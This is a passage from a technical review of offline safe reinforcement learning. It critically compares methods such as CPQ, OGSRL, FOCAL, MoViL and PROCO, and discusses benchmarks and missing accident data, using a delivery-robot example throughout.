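where $\nu$ draws flagged actions. The first term fits the logged costs and the second pushes up the estimates for flagged actions. In practice, the algorithm adjusts $\alpha$ until those estimates reach about 1.5 times the budget.

The reward critic has to ignore whatever the cost critic considers unsafe. Its training target is

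$$r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\mathbf{1}\{Q_c(s',a')\le b\}\,Q_r(s',a')\big],$$

so an action with an estimated cost over the budget contributes no future reward, and its reward estimate can't spread to earlier steps. The policy then maximizes reward with the same filter. Replacing a reward with zero is cautious here only because Xu and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative.

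For the robot, the method would flag driving fast on a crowded street and raise its estimated cost from 0.06 to about 0.075. That is over the budget of 0.05, so the filter removes the reward of 2 for driving fast, and driving slowly, with a reward of 1, becomes the better choice.

Raising one of a neural network's estimates also changes the estimates for similar inputs. Xu and colleagues report that the raised costs spill over to familiar actions near the edge of the data. They first used the distorted critic in the usual way, subtracting a multiple of the cost from the reward, but this did not work well in preliminary experiments, so they switched to a filter. The filter is less sensitive to the size of the distortion, but it can still misclassify an action whose cost is near the limit. For example, a slow crowded crossing has a cost of exactly 0.05. If spillover raises the estimate to 0.051,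 the filter removes the reward of both speeds on crowded streets, and the policy is no longer rewarded for slowing down.

The theorem about the raised costs doesn't cover the robot's problem either. Its increase for each flagged action is proportional to $\nu(a\mid s)/\pi_b(a\mid s)$, so it applies only to actions that have a positive probability under the behavior policy, however small. For an action with zero probability, no logged cost limits the estimate, and how far it rises depends on the network and the training settings.

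CPQ also detects only unfamiliar actions in logged states. Xu and colleagues don't address unfamiliar states because all the training states come from the log. The deployed policy may still reach unfamiliar states through a series of familiar actions, as the robot did when its brakes overheated.

### Limiting visits to unfamiliar states

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, address this gap with a method called OGSRL. A classifier, the "guardian", outputs $\hat g(s,a)=1$ if a state-action pair is unfamiliar and 0 if it resembles the log. Visits to unfamiliar pairs become a second cost with its own limit:

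$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\hat g(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le b_g.$$

This limit is useful even if the cost model is completely wrong outside the log. With one decision per episode, a limit of 0.02 means that at most 2 percent of crossings are unfamiliar. Even if every one of them has an incident, they add at most 0.02 to the average cost, so the robot meets its budget of 0.05 as long as the familiar crossings contribute at most 0.03. In longer runs, a single unfamiliar step can lead to many costly ones, so the limit has to be much lower to give the same protection.

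In theory, the guardian is a polynomial whose low values enclose nearly all the logged pairs in as small a region as possible. Suppose the region may leave out a share $\alpha_c$ of the logged pairs, and the best possible region leaves out a smaller share $\alpha$. The theorem bounds the probability that the fitted region includes any pair outside the support, and the bound falls as the number of logged pairs $N$ grows. In the May 2025 version, the bound is $\exp(-2N^2(\alpha_c-\alpha))$ in the theorem but $\exp(-2N(\alpha_c-\alpha)^2)$ in the proof. For 95 percent confidence with $\alpha_c-\alpha=0.01$, the theorem's formula requires 13 logged pairs and the proof's requires about 15,000. The proof also treats the fitted region as lying inside the best one because it is smaller, which doesn't follow.

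A further theorem compares a policy's estimated total cost with its true one. If the policy meets the limit on unfamiliar visits, the error is at most $\varepsilon_k+\varepsilon_H$ with probability at least $1-2\beta-4\delta$, where $\beta$ is the permitted chance of leaving the familiar region within $H$ steps and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of a statistical error. The two parts are

$$\varepsilon_k\propto h^{\zeta}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N\,h^{2n+m}}},\qquad \varepsilon_H=\frac{\gamma^{H+1}(2-\gamma)\,c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

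The first is the transition model's error inside the region. It depends on the number of state variables $n$ and action variables $m$, the smoothness $\zeta$ of the data's density, and a bandwidth $h$, which sets how wide a range of similar cases the model uses. The second allows for anything that might happen after step $H$.

Both parts are too large to be informative in the paper's application, which has 13 state variables and 2 action variables. With a bandwidth of 0.5 and $\delta=0.05$, reducing the square root to 0.1 would take about 80 billion logged steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $H=20$, the length of the patient records, $\varepsilon_H$ is over 8,000 times the largest one-step cost, although the total discounted cost can't exceed 100 times that amount. The policy would have to stay in the familiar region for more than 900 steps for $\varepsilon_H$ to fall below the largest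 one-step cost.

The assumptions are also demanding. The data density must exceed a fixed minimum everywhere in the familiar region, which Yan and colleagues call a strong assumption. This assumption excludes the thinly covered areas where safety estimates are least reliable. The algorithm also uses its learned transition model to check the limit on unfamiliar visits, so the guarantee holds only if that model correctly predicts where the policy goes. Yan and colleagues support this step with an argument they call heuristic. The argument works best when $H$ is small, but a small $H$ makes $\varepsilon_H$ large.

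### How the sepsis study estimated deaths

Yan and colleagues tested OGSRL on records of 18,923 intensive-care stays with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The policy chose doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) every four hours. The reward was higher when a standard organ-failure score was lower. They defined the safety costs with written rules, under which a violation occurred when blood oxygen saturation fell below 92 percent or urine output below 0.5 milliliters per kilogram per hour. For the guardian, they replaced the polynomial with an estimate of the data's density and set the threshold so that a chosen share of the logged pairs fell below it.

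The main result is an estimated 78 percent drop in mortality, from 6.32 percent under the clinicians' treatment to 1.38 percent under the new policy. No patient received the new treatment. The 1.38 percent is the share of simulated patients who reached a "dead" state. The simulator was a nearest-neighbor model, which predicts what happens to a patient after a treatment by finding similar cases in the records and using what happened to them next.

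This estimate requires extrapolation whenever the records include no patient of that kind who received the proposed treatment. The nearest cases are then patients who received something else or were in a different condition. Similarly, for a fast crowded crossing, a nearest-neighbor model would use the robot's slow crowded crossings and fast clear ones. Any average of their incident rates is between 0.02 and 0.05, but the true rate is 0.60.

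The guardian should reduce this problem but not remove it, because it steers the policy toward patient-treatment combinations that resemble the records. The policy's doses matched the clinicians' only 55 percent of the time, even though the researchers counted any dose within a set distance as a match. The same kind of nearest-neighbor model also served as the training environment. If the policy learned to exploit an error in that model, the evaluation would probably repeat the error and count the patient as a survivor. And if doctors chose doses partly from bedside signs that the 13 variables omit, even predictions for familiar treatments could be biased.

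In the study's other results, the guardian had no consistent effect on estimated deaths. Adding it to conservative Q-learning, a standard offline method, raised estimated mortality from 4.86 to 5.53 percent, and adding it to a variant raised the estimate from 4.81 to 5.17 percent. The benefit appeared in methods that train inside the simulator. Without a guardian, those methods proposed doses so erratic that the researchers could not estimate mortality. The study is good evidence that the guardian prevents such erratic dosing, but weak evidence about its effect on survival.

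### The DSRL benchmark

A simulator with known rules avoids this difficulty because researchers can run the learned policy and count its violations. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced the DSRL collection for this purpose in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It contains 75,207 logged runs from 38 tasks in three simulators. For each task, they trained policies with several safe learning algorithms at different cost limits, so the runs range from cautious to reckless. They then thinned out runs with nearly the same total reward and cost.

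The benchmark divides a policy's average cost per run by the limit to get its normalized cost, and counts the policy as safe if this is at most 1. In the original experiments, each figure is an average over three limits, three training runs and 20 test runs per policy. Later papers use the same logs with a single limit per task. The table shows the number of tasks on which each method went over the limit in the main results of three papers. The original paper gives figures for 23 of the 38 tasks, and the other two, both from 2026, introduce the methods FOCAL and MoViL.

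| Method | Original paper | FOCAL paper | MoViL paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating all logged runs | 17 of 23 | 26 of 26 | – |
| Imitating only the safe runs | 4 of 23 | – | – |
| BCQ-Lagrangian (offline learning with a price on cost) | 16 of 23 | 25 of 26 | 15 of 17 |
| COptiDICE (reweights logged steps) | 16 of 23 | 24 of 26 | – |
| CPQ | 12 of 23 | 14 of 26 | 4 of 17 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer (imitates runs with a requested reward and cost) | 10 of 23 | 16 of 26 | 11 of 17 |
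| LSPC (2025) | – | 11 of 26 | 8 of 17 |
| FISOR (2024) | – | 0 of 26 | 1 of 17 |
| FOCAL (2026) | – | 0 of 26 | – |
| MoViL (2026) | – | – | 0 of 17 |

In the original results, the safest method was also the simplest. It discarded every run over the limit and imitated the rest. The methods that estimated future cost did much worse, sometimes exceeding the limit and sometimes earning very little reward. CPQ incurred 12.5 times the permitted cost on one task in which a simulated car has to press buttons. On the driving tasks its costs were close to zero, but its average reward was lower than that of the worst run in the benchmark's data. Liu and colleagues blame errors in the cost critic, because an underestimate removes the penalty for dangerous behavior and an overestimate makes the policy too cautious to do the task.

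The columns aren't directly comparable because the FOCAL paper allows a cost of 10 per run on one group of tasks and 5 on the others, while the MoViL paper allows 10 throughout. Results for the same method on the same task can also differ widely. On one easy driving task with dense traffic, FISOR's average cost per run works out to about 1.3 in the FOCAL paper and 12.6 in the MoViL paper. Four of CPQ's normalized costs are identical in the two tables, although the FOCAL paper divides by 5 on those tasks and the MoViL paper by 10, so at least one set of baseline figures probably doesn't match its stated limit.

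### Methods based on feasibility

The methods at the bottom of the table, apart from LSPC, estimate feasibility instead of expected total cost. A state is infeasible if no policy can avoid a violation from there, even if none has happened yet. For example, a robot that needs 4 meters to stop is in an infeasible state when someone steps out 3 meters ahead.

FOCAL, the method in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, builds on FISOR's way of learning this from a log. It gives each state a score $h(s)$ of $-1$ if the state has no cost and 25 if it has one. A hazard critic $Q_h$ then learns from the target

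$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\big\{h(s),\,V_h(s')\big\},$$

where $V_h(s')$ estimates the hazard of the next state under the safest logged actions. Because of the maximum, one later violation is enough to make an earlier state hazardous, and harmless steps can't offset it. The method estimates $V_h$ only from actions in the log, so it avoids bootstrapping from unlogged ones. In states that appear feasible, the policy learns to increase reward, and in the others it learns to reduce the hazard.

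When FOCAL runs, a generative model proposes 16 actions, some of which may not be in the log. The hazard critic removes those it classifies as unsafe, and the policy takes the remaining action with the highest estimated reward. This selection favors actions whose hazard the critic underestimates. According to the paper, the critic classifies some unsafe actions as feasible, so FOCAL can't guarantee safety in every state.

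FOCAL's average cost is within the limit on all 26 tasks, but individual training runs can exceed it. On one navigation task, the mean normalized cost over three training runs is 0.65, with a standard deviation of 1.10. Costs can't be negative, so one of the three runs must have had about 1.9 times the permitted cost. The benchmark is also lenient toward methods that aim for no violations, because it allows them an average cost of 5 or 10. FOCAL passes a driving task of medium difficulty with an average cost of about 4.7 per run, in a simulator where costs come from collisions and leaving the road.

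*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* presents MoViL, which learns feasibility as a series of yes-or-no questions. MoViL starts with every state that is safe now. It then keeps those from which logged behavior often leads safely to another state in the set, and repeats this with the smaller set. After $k$ rounds, the set should contain the states from which the system can stay safe for $k$ more steps.

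MoViL provably recovers a set of safe states under three main conditions: each action has only one possible result, the behavior policy had at least some minimum probability of staying inside the set from every state in it, and the classifier's error is below a fixed bound at every state still under consideration. The last condition is the hardest to check because it covers states with little or no data. In the experiments, MoViL keeps a state if the estimated probability of a safe next step under the behavior policy is at least 10 percent, or if the log shows a long enough run without violations from that state. If the behavior policy had escaped from one kind of dangerous state only 1 percent of the time, MoViL would keep the recorded state that led to the escape but could reject others just like it.

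The MoViL paper compares the learned safe sets with a numerical solution for a simulated car that has to steer around a circular obstacle. MoViL misclassified 0.42 percent of the unsafe states as safe and 0.62 percent of the safe states as unsafe. FISOR classified no unsafe states as safe, but it rejected 5.5 percent of the safe ones. The log contained 200,000 steps of random steering, with starting points spread across the whole area and near the obstacle. The test therefore shows that MoViL is accurate when the log has excellent coverage.

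On the benchmark, MoViL's highest normalized cost was 0.11. Much of its low cost seems to come from the logged runs it imitates. Among runs with a cost of at most 10, its basic policy copies the 20% with the highest reward. A cost critic chooses among ten similar actions only if the safety classifier scores the policy's action below 0.99. On eight robot tasks, the basic policy alone kept the average cost within the limit, and adding the classifier reduced it further.

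### When every model agrees

FOCAL and MoViL each train two safety networks and use the more cautious estimate. Other methods, such as that of Guo and colleagues, train a larger ensemble and treat disagreement among its members as a measure of uncertainty. Whether this helps depends on what makes the members differ.

One common method trains each member on a random resample of the log. Suppose the robot's designers do this with the additive model. The estimate for a fast crowded crossing is the fast clear rate plus the slow crowded rate minus the slow clear rate, so its standard deviation across members is about

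$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02\times0.98}{400}+\frac{0.05\times0.95}{200}+\frac{0.01\times0.99}{400}}\approx0.018.$$

Adding two standard deviations to the estimate of 0.06 gives about 0.095, still far below the true rate of 0.60. With ten times as many logged crossings, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.006, so the ensemble's estimate for fast crowded crossings would look more certain even though the larger log still contained none.

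Another method starts each member from different random values. Suppose the model includes the extra term $\theta\cdot\text{fast}\cdot\text{crowded}$. This term is zero throughout the log, so training never changes $\theta$, and each member keeps its starting value. The disagreement then equals the spread of the starting values. If these have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, adding two standard deviations to the estimate gives 0.16 for a fast crowded crossing and a cost of $0.016+0.2\times0.16=0.048$ for "always fast", which is within budget. With a standard deviation of 0.10, the cost is 0.068, which is over budget. Whether the policy passes therefore depends on a setting unrelated to the streets. If the designers also use weight decay, which shrinks every coefficient a little at each step, $\theta$ goes to zero in every member and they all estimate 0.06.

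Disagreement between ensemble members is more useful when the log has a few examples. Suppose it has two fast crowded crossings, one of which ended in an incident, and a flexible model estimates the incident rate for such crossings separately. If each member trains on two random draws from this pair, with repeats allowed, a quarter of the members estimate a rate of 0, half estimate 0.5 and a quarter estimate 1, which is a clear warning. But if both crossings ended safely, as they would 16 percent of the time, every resample contains only safe crossings and every member estimates a rate of 0.

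An ensemble can show that an estimate is sensitive to noise in the log or to the starting values, but agreement among its members isn't evidence that an unlogged action is safe. The FOCAL paper lists uncertainty estimates for its hazard critic as future work, and these would need a separate check of whether the log covers the action.

### Safe behavior from the wrong reward

A policy can also stay within its limit for reasons unrelated to its cost estimates. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Anqi Li, Dipendra Misra, Andrey Kolobov and Ching-An Cheng used offline algorithms to train policies on standard datasets with deliberately wrong rewards, such as zero for every step or the negative of the true reward. On many datasets, the policies still performed well and behaved safely.

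They explain this by a combination of pessimism and bias in the data. A pessimistic algorithm predicts bad results outside the log, so it has a long-term incentive to stay inside, whatever the rewards are. If the log consists mostly of competent behavior, staying inside means behaving competently. In many simulated walking tasks, for example, a run ends when the robot falls, so a policy has to keep the robot upright to stay among logged situations for as long as possible.

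The robot's log has a strong bias of this kind. An algorithm that takes only logged actions will drive slowly on crowded streets, because the log contains only slow driving there. Its cost is 0.018 if it drives slowly on clear streets and 0.026 if it drives fast on them, so it meets the budget of 0.05 whatever the reward, without a cost model. If the old controller had always driven fast on crowded streets, the same algorithm would exceed the budget whatever the reward, with a cost of at least $0.8\times0.01+0.2\times0.60=0.128$.

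Good results from a pessimistic algorithm are weak evidence that its cost model is accurate. Researchers could test this by retraining the algorithm with shuffled cost labels. If the policy still met the limit, its safety would come from the logged behavior. The labels probably matter on DSRL, since imitating all the runs broke the limit on 17 of 23 tasks, while imitating only the safe ones broke it on 4. But imitating only the safe runs requires correct labels to identify them.

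### What the benchmark supplies

DSRL provides two things that many real logs lack: numerous violations and a correct cost for every step.

The violations in DSRL's data are the kind of examples that the robot's log lacks. A log collected the way DSRL's were would include runs by a reckless controller, with perhaps 100 fast crowded crossings and about 60 incidents. Even a simple table of averages would then show that these crossings are dangerous. If an algorithm trained on such a log avoids them, it has learned from examples, and its success is little evidence of how it would extrapolate without them. Liu and colleagues supply a filter that makes logs harder by deleting runs within a chosen range of reward and cost, but the results in the table don't use it.

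Correct costs help in training the critics, choosing safe runs to imitate and scoring the final policy. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by giving some high-cost runs a low cost and a higher reward. Several methods got much worse, and CPQ's rewards fell sharply on one group of tasks while its costs rose. A learned cost model could introduce a similar error by underestimating the cost of a rewarding but dangerous action.

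Scoring with the true cost also lets researchers compare settings. In the FOCAL paper, policies broke the limit on a navigation task at all three fixed levels of randomness in the proposed actions, with normalized costs from 1.36 to 1.63. Varying the randomness with the estimated hazard reduced the cost to 0.80. Someone with only a log couldn't have made this comparison, because it required running the policies.

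Without logged violations, the feasibility methods have nothing to learn from. Every state in the log then has $h(s)=-1$, and FOCAL's training target is

$$(1-\gamma)(-1)+\gamma\max\{-1,-1\}=-1$$

at every step. The hazard critic fits the log perfectly by giving every state and action the lowest possible hazard. MoViL's classifier would likewise see only positive labels. Each method could then approve a fast crowded crossing, and only the tendency to imitate the log would keep the robot from making one.

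## What if the logs contain few or no accidents?

Logs often contain no violations because people work hard to prevent them. Operators avoid actions they consider dangerous, supervisors take over when something is about to go wrong, and runs end before harm occurs. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) cites earlier work in which agents trained under human supervision without a catastrophe. Failures that do occur may be left out of the data. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of data for robots that handle objects, finds that dataset builders frequently discard failed and near-failed runs or label them only coarsely.

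### Which accidents go missing

Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, estimated how many accidents were missing from a driving log because human operators had prevented them. Waymo's self-driving cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all with a trained operator who could take over. The cars were in 18 contacts, including very minor ones. The researchers then simulated what would have happened without each takeover and found 29 more contacts.

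| Kind of contact | Actual | Simulated, without the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled (crossing or turning paths) | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |

In all 14 actual rear-end contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo car, and an operator can do little to prevent that. Operators were much better at preventing collisions on crossing paths. A cost model trained on the actual contacts would therefore learn mostly about being hit from behind and almost nothing about turning across traffic. The simulated figures depend on a model of how other drivers react, but the difference between the two columns is large.

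Randomly missing records would do less damage. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) calls missing data ignorable when the gaps are unrelated to the outcome, as with follow-up appointments that patients miss at random. The gaps are nonignorable when they depend on the outcome, as when patients leave the hospital early and the outcome is their health. If a share $p$ of cases is harmful, and harmful and harmless cases stay in the log with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_0$, the harmful share of the log is

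$$\frac{p\,q_1}{p\,q_1+(1-p)\,q_0}.$$

This equals $p$ if $q_1=q_0$. Suppose the delivery robot made 1,000 fast crowded crossings and 600 ended in incidents. Losing nine tenths of the records at random would leave about 100 crossings, about 60 of them with incidents, so the rate would still be about 0.60. Losing 99 percent of the crossings with incidents and none of the others would leave 406 crossings, 6 of them with incidents, a rate of 0.015. The overlap tests would not detect this loss, because the log would still contain hundreds of fast crowded crossings.

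Hospital records have a similar problem. If a risk model doesn't account for treatment, it estimates the risk under whatever treatment the recorded patients received, as *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* explains. If doctors then treat patients differently because of the model, its predictions no longer apply. *The early warning paradox* (Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) uses data from King's College Hospital to show that evaluations of new models can give paradoxical results if they overlook the warning system already in use.

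### A run stopped just before a collision

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes robot data collection in which people stop a run whenever the robot is about to hit an obstacle. The last logged state breaks no rule, but the robot's momentum would soon have caused a collision.

For example, suppose the delivery robot drives at 4 m/s toward a person standing in its path. As before, it brakes at 2 m/s², so it needs 4 meters to stop. A supervisor grabs it when it is 3 meters from the person, and the run ends.

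| Time | Distance | Logged cost | Result if the robot brakes from here without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 7 m | 0 | Stops 3 m short |
| 0.5 s | 5 m | 0 | Stops 1 m short |
| 1.0 s | 3 m | 0 | Hits the person at 2 m/s |

The last state is infeasible, although its cost label is correct because no collision has happened. The log doesn't include the next second. The supervisor was part of the behavior policy, so the log never shows what the robot would do at 3 meters without the supervisor. If the log records only the robot's own commands, an overlap test can't detect this.

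A cost model trained on a log with no accidents can predict zero everywhere and be 100 percent accurate on both the training data and a held-out part of the log. Its accuracy would be the same whether the unlogged actions were harmless or deadly.

Counting clean runs has a similar limitation. If $n$ independent crossings produce no incidents, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the incident rate $p$ solves $(1-p)^n=0.05$, which gives about $3/n$. For 1,000 crossings the bound is 0.3 percent, but it applies only to crossings with a supervisor ready to grab the robot.

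Recording takeovers preserves some of the missing information. *MILE* (2025) records runs both with and without human intervention, and cites a method that gives a negative reward to states where a person intervened and zero to all others. Such labels can be far too pessimistic if people also take over for routine reasons, so it helps to record why the person took over. At Waymo, more than 99.9 percent of takeovers would not have led to contact, so the 29 simulated contacts came from over 29,000 takeovers.

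### How PROCO generates imagined accidents

Xue and colleagues' method, PROCO, replaces the missing violations with imagined ones. It needs a log of safe behavior and a written description of the hazard, and preferably up to 100 unsafe transitions.

A language model first turns the description into a short program that labels any state as safe or unsafe. (*E²CFD*, a 2024 paper on cost function design, had already used a language model for this purpose.) PROCO instructs the model to write a conservative program that also flags states close to a violation. It then checks that the program flags every unsafe example and between 10 and 30 percent of the safe log. If the program fails, PROCO sends the results back to the language model for another try, up to ten times. If no version passes, PROCO uses the one that comes closest.

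In one task, a simulated robot has to stay at least 0.3 meters from hazards and avoid touching pillars. The first program flagged states within 0.3 meters of a hazard or 0.45 meters of a pillar, which made up only 2 percent of the safe log. The second raised the distances to 0.6 and 0.75 meters and flagged 40 percent. The third used 0.45 and 0.6 meters, and PROCO accepted it.

The unsafe examples can also reveal errors in the description. For a walking robot with a speed limit, a program with a 5 percent safety margin caught 98 of the 100 violations. The log recorded speed at the end of each step, but the robot could exceed the limit during the step. Increasing the margin to 15 percent solved the problem.

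PROCO also trains seven transition models on the log and keeps the five that best predict held-out transitions. It uses these models to simulate the current policy from logged states, with random noise added to the policy's actions. It keeps only the simulated runs that the program flags as unsafe, and also uses the program to relabel the log.

A hazard critic like FISOR's learns from both sets of data. The score $h(s)$ is again negative for a safe state and positive for an unsafe one. If $s'_i$ is the next state that model $i$ predicts, the worst prediction for an imagined step has a hazard of

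$$W(s,a)=\max_{i}\,\min_{a'}\,Q_h(s'_i,a'),$$

and the conservative update is

$$Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\{W(s,a),\,h(s)\}.$$

The minimum in $W$ assumes that the robot will respond as safely as it can. An action is therefore hazardous if any model predicts a state with no safe way out. For logged steps, the update uses the recorded next state.

In the stopped run, a robot that brakes at 3 meters is 1.25 meters from the person after half a second and hits them after a full second. With half-second steps, the collision is two steps away, but PROCO's main experiments use only one imagined step. One step is enough if the program flags any distance under 1.5 meters as unsafe, since the robot is already at 1.25 meters by then. If safe states score $-1$, unsafe ones score 25 and the discount factor is 0.99, the target for braking at 3 meters is $0.01\times(-1)+0.99\times25=24.74$.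 Without the imagined step and the relabeling, it would be $-1$.

The policy and the reward critic still train only on the log, so errors in the imagined runs affect them only through the hazard estimates.

### What the theorem assumes

Xue and colleagues prove that every action in an infeasible state gets a positive hazard estimate if the discount factor is close enough to 1. The theorem has two main assumptions. A violation must follow within some fixed number of steps, whatever the robot does. The transition models must also be "calibrated", meaning here that the true next state is always among their predictions. The proof follows every model's predictions at every step, so at least one predicted path matches the real one and reaches the violation.

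A violation $k$ steps ahead gives an estimate of at least

$$h_{\min}+\gamma^k\,(h_{\max}-h_{\min}).$$

With scores of $-1$ and 25 and a discount factor of 0.99, this stays positive for up to 324 steps, so the condition on the discount factor is mild. The calibration assumption is much harder to meet, and Xue and colleagues acknowledge that it rarely holds in practice. They also prove a weaker bound for imperfect models, in which the guaranteed hazard falls as the violation gets further away. They therefore use the conservative cost function, which brings the nearest flagged state closer.

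The weaker bound is too optimistic as written. It uses a KL divergence $\delta$ to measure the model error at each step, and it limits the drift in the distribution of states to $\delta$ per step. The general limit is $\sqrt{\delta/2}$, which is about seven times as large when $\delta=0.01$.

### Results on logs without violations

Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 simulated tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of environments for safe learning. They took logs from DSRL, removed the unsafe data, and kept 100 unsafe examples per task to check the cost function. The logs still included states from which a violation could no longer be avoided. Each result averages three training runs with 20 test episodes each. The cost limit is 10 per run.

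| Method | Average reward | Average normalized cost | Safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the log | 0.36 | 4.44 | 0 of 17 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 0.57 | 7.84 | 1 of 17 |
| CCAC (conservative cost estimates) | 0.08 | 12.55 | 3 of 17 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 of 17 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 of 17 |
| CAPS (switches policies to suit the limit) | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 of 17 |
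| CAPS with PROCO | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 of 17 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 of 17 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 of 17 |

FISOR was among the safest methods on the full benchmark, but it failed every task when it had no violations to learn from. Imitation trained on data without violations also failed every task, probably because it copied the actions leading up to an accident until the point where the log stopped.

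PROCO greatly reduced costs but also eliminated most of the reward. With FISOR, the average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and it was about zero on both tasks in which a simulated car presses buttons. The average cost was still 0.60, which corresponds to 6 per run, although the stated goal is zero.

Most of the improvement came from the written cost function. Using it to relabel the log, without any transition model, reduced FISOR's average cost from 10.70 to 1.27. Adding the imagined steps brought it down to 0.60. Other changes to the full method had these effects:

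| Variant of FISOR with PROCO | Average reward | Average normalized cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Cost function not asked to be conservative | 0.17 | 1.51 |
| No checking of the cost function | 0.15 | 1.45 |
| Log not relabeled | 0.17 | 1.01 |
| No random noise in imagined actions | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Imagined data used for reward and policy too | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Two imagined steps | 0.07 | 0.87 |
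| Five imagined steps | 0.15 | 4.41 |

Longer imagined runs hurt results mostly in the navigation tasks, where the transition models were less accurate. The choice of language model mattered less. The average cost was 0.60 with GPT o4-mini, 0.61 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.97 with DeepSeek R1.

PROCO still helped when the logs contained a few real accidents. When the researchers put 10 percent of the unsafe data back, FISOR's average cost was still around 7, compared with about 0.75 for PROCO. When they put all of it back, PROCO still lowered costs but also reduced reward somewhat.

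Xue and colleagues also prove that if adding PROCO lowers the hazard estimate for a logged state, the estimate stays positive. They conclude that PROCO won't make a policy less safe by underestimating hazards. But higher hazard estimates don't guarantee safer behavior, since a policy avoiding a false hazard can move toward a real one. On the walking task, adding PROCO raised LSPC's normalized cost from 0.00 to 2.08 and CAPS's from 0.39 to 2.83.

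### Where the imagined accidents can go wrong

The written description may leave out a hazard. If the delivery robot's description mentions people but not glass doors, the program won't flag a door, and the safe log has no broken glass to reveal the omission. Unsafe examples help only if they include that kind of accident. If that kind makes up 2 percent of violations, a random sample of 100 will miss it 13 percent of the time. Without any unsafe examples, the only check left is the share of safe states the program flags, and a program that flagged a random fifth of them would pass.

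The transition models also have to extrapolate where their predictions matter most. If supervisors end every run at 3 meters, the log doesn't show what would have happened next. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a model trained on data in which a simulated car never entered one of two forbidden regions. When the model simulated driving into that region, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place outside it.

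Using several models doesn't ensure that one of them is right. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a model of a simulated car on 1,500 runs and then added a slippery zone that made the car 1.5 times as fast. An ensemble's predictions kept agreeing until the car crashed, which is how PROCO's calibration assumption would fail. Cao and Bansal's method compares each prediction with what the robot observes next and becomes more cautious as the error grows. This prevented the crash, but it requires observations from the deployed robot, so it can't correct a policy before deployment.

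Seo and colleagues instead treat any transition on which their models disagree too much as a failure, so they don't need to describe the hazard. They tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three. Over 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed 41 percent of the time without a safety filter. A filter trained only on successful runs cut this to 28 percent by avoiding unfamiliar transitions, and adding failures to the training data cut it to 20 percent.

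PROCO also requires state variables that a program can interpret, such as distance or speed. Xue and colleagues say it can't yet work from camera images. Methods that use images usually compress them into a learned state, which may omit the hazard. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which a safety filter failed for this reason.

### When avoidance is treated as evidence of danger

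Another approach is to learn from what people chose not to do. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the task as using demonstrations of experts' behavior to infer the unstated constraints they obey. If an expert consistently passes up a large reward, a constraint may explain why.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable. As *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes it, their procedure starts with no constraints and repeatedly forbids the state-action pair that most increases that probability. The procedure assumes that an expert chooses among permitted runs $\tau$ with probability proportional to $e^{r(\tau)}$, where $r(\tau)$ is the reward.

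On a crowded street, the delivery robot earns 2 for crossing fast and 1 for crossing slowly. Without a constraint, the old controller would cross slowly with probability $e/(e+e^2)\approx0.27$, so the probability of 200 slow crossings out of 200 would be about $10^{-114}$. If a constraint forbids fast crossings on crowded streets, that probability is 1. The method therefore infers the constraint the robot needs, even though the log contains no accidents.

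The inference depends on knowing the expert's reward, as *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes explicit. Suppose driving fast on crowded streets is harmless but requires a permit that costs the equivalent of 10 units of reward. The controller would then drive fast about once in 8,000 crossings, and there would be a 98 percent chance of seeing 200 slow crossings in a row. An analyst who didn't know about the permit would infer a danger that doesn't exist. Habit can have the same effect, for example if a programmer copied a low speed setting from an older robot.

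In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) point out that such methods often forbid everything the expert didn't do. The researchers reduce this problem by looking for one constraint that fits several tasks with different rewards. If the controller earned 20 extra units of reward for speed when carrying urgent medicine and still drove slowly, the permit would no longer explain its behavior, but a fixed habit still could.

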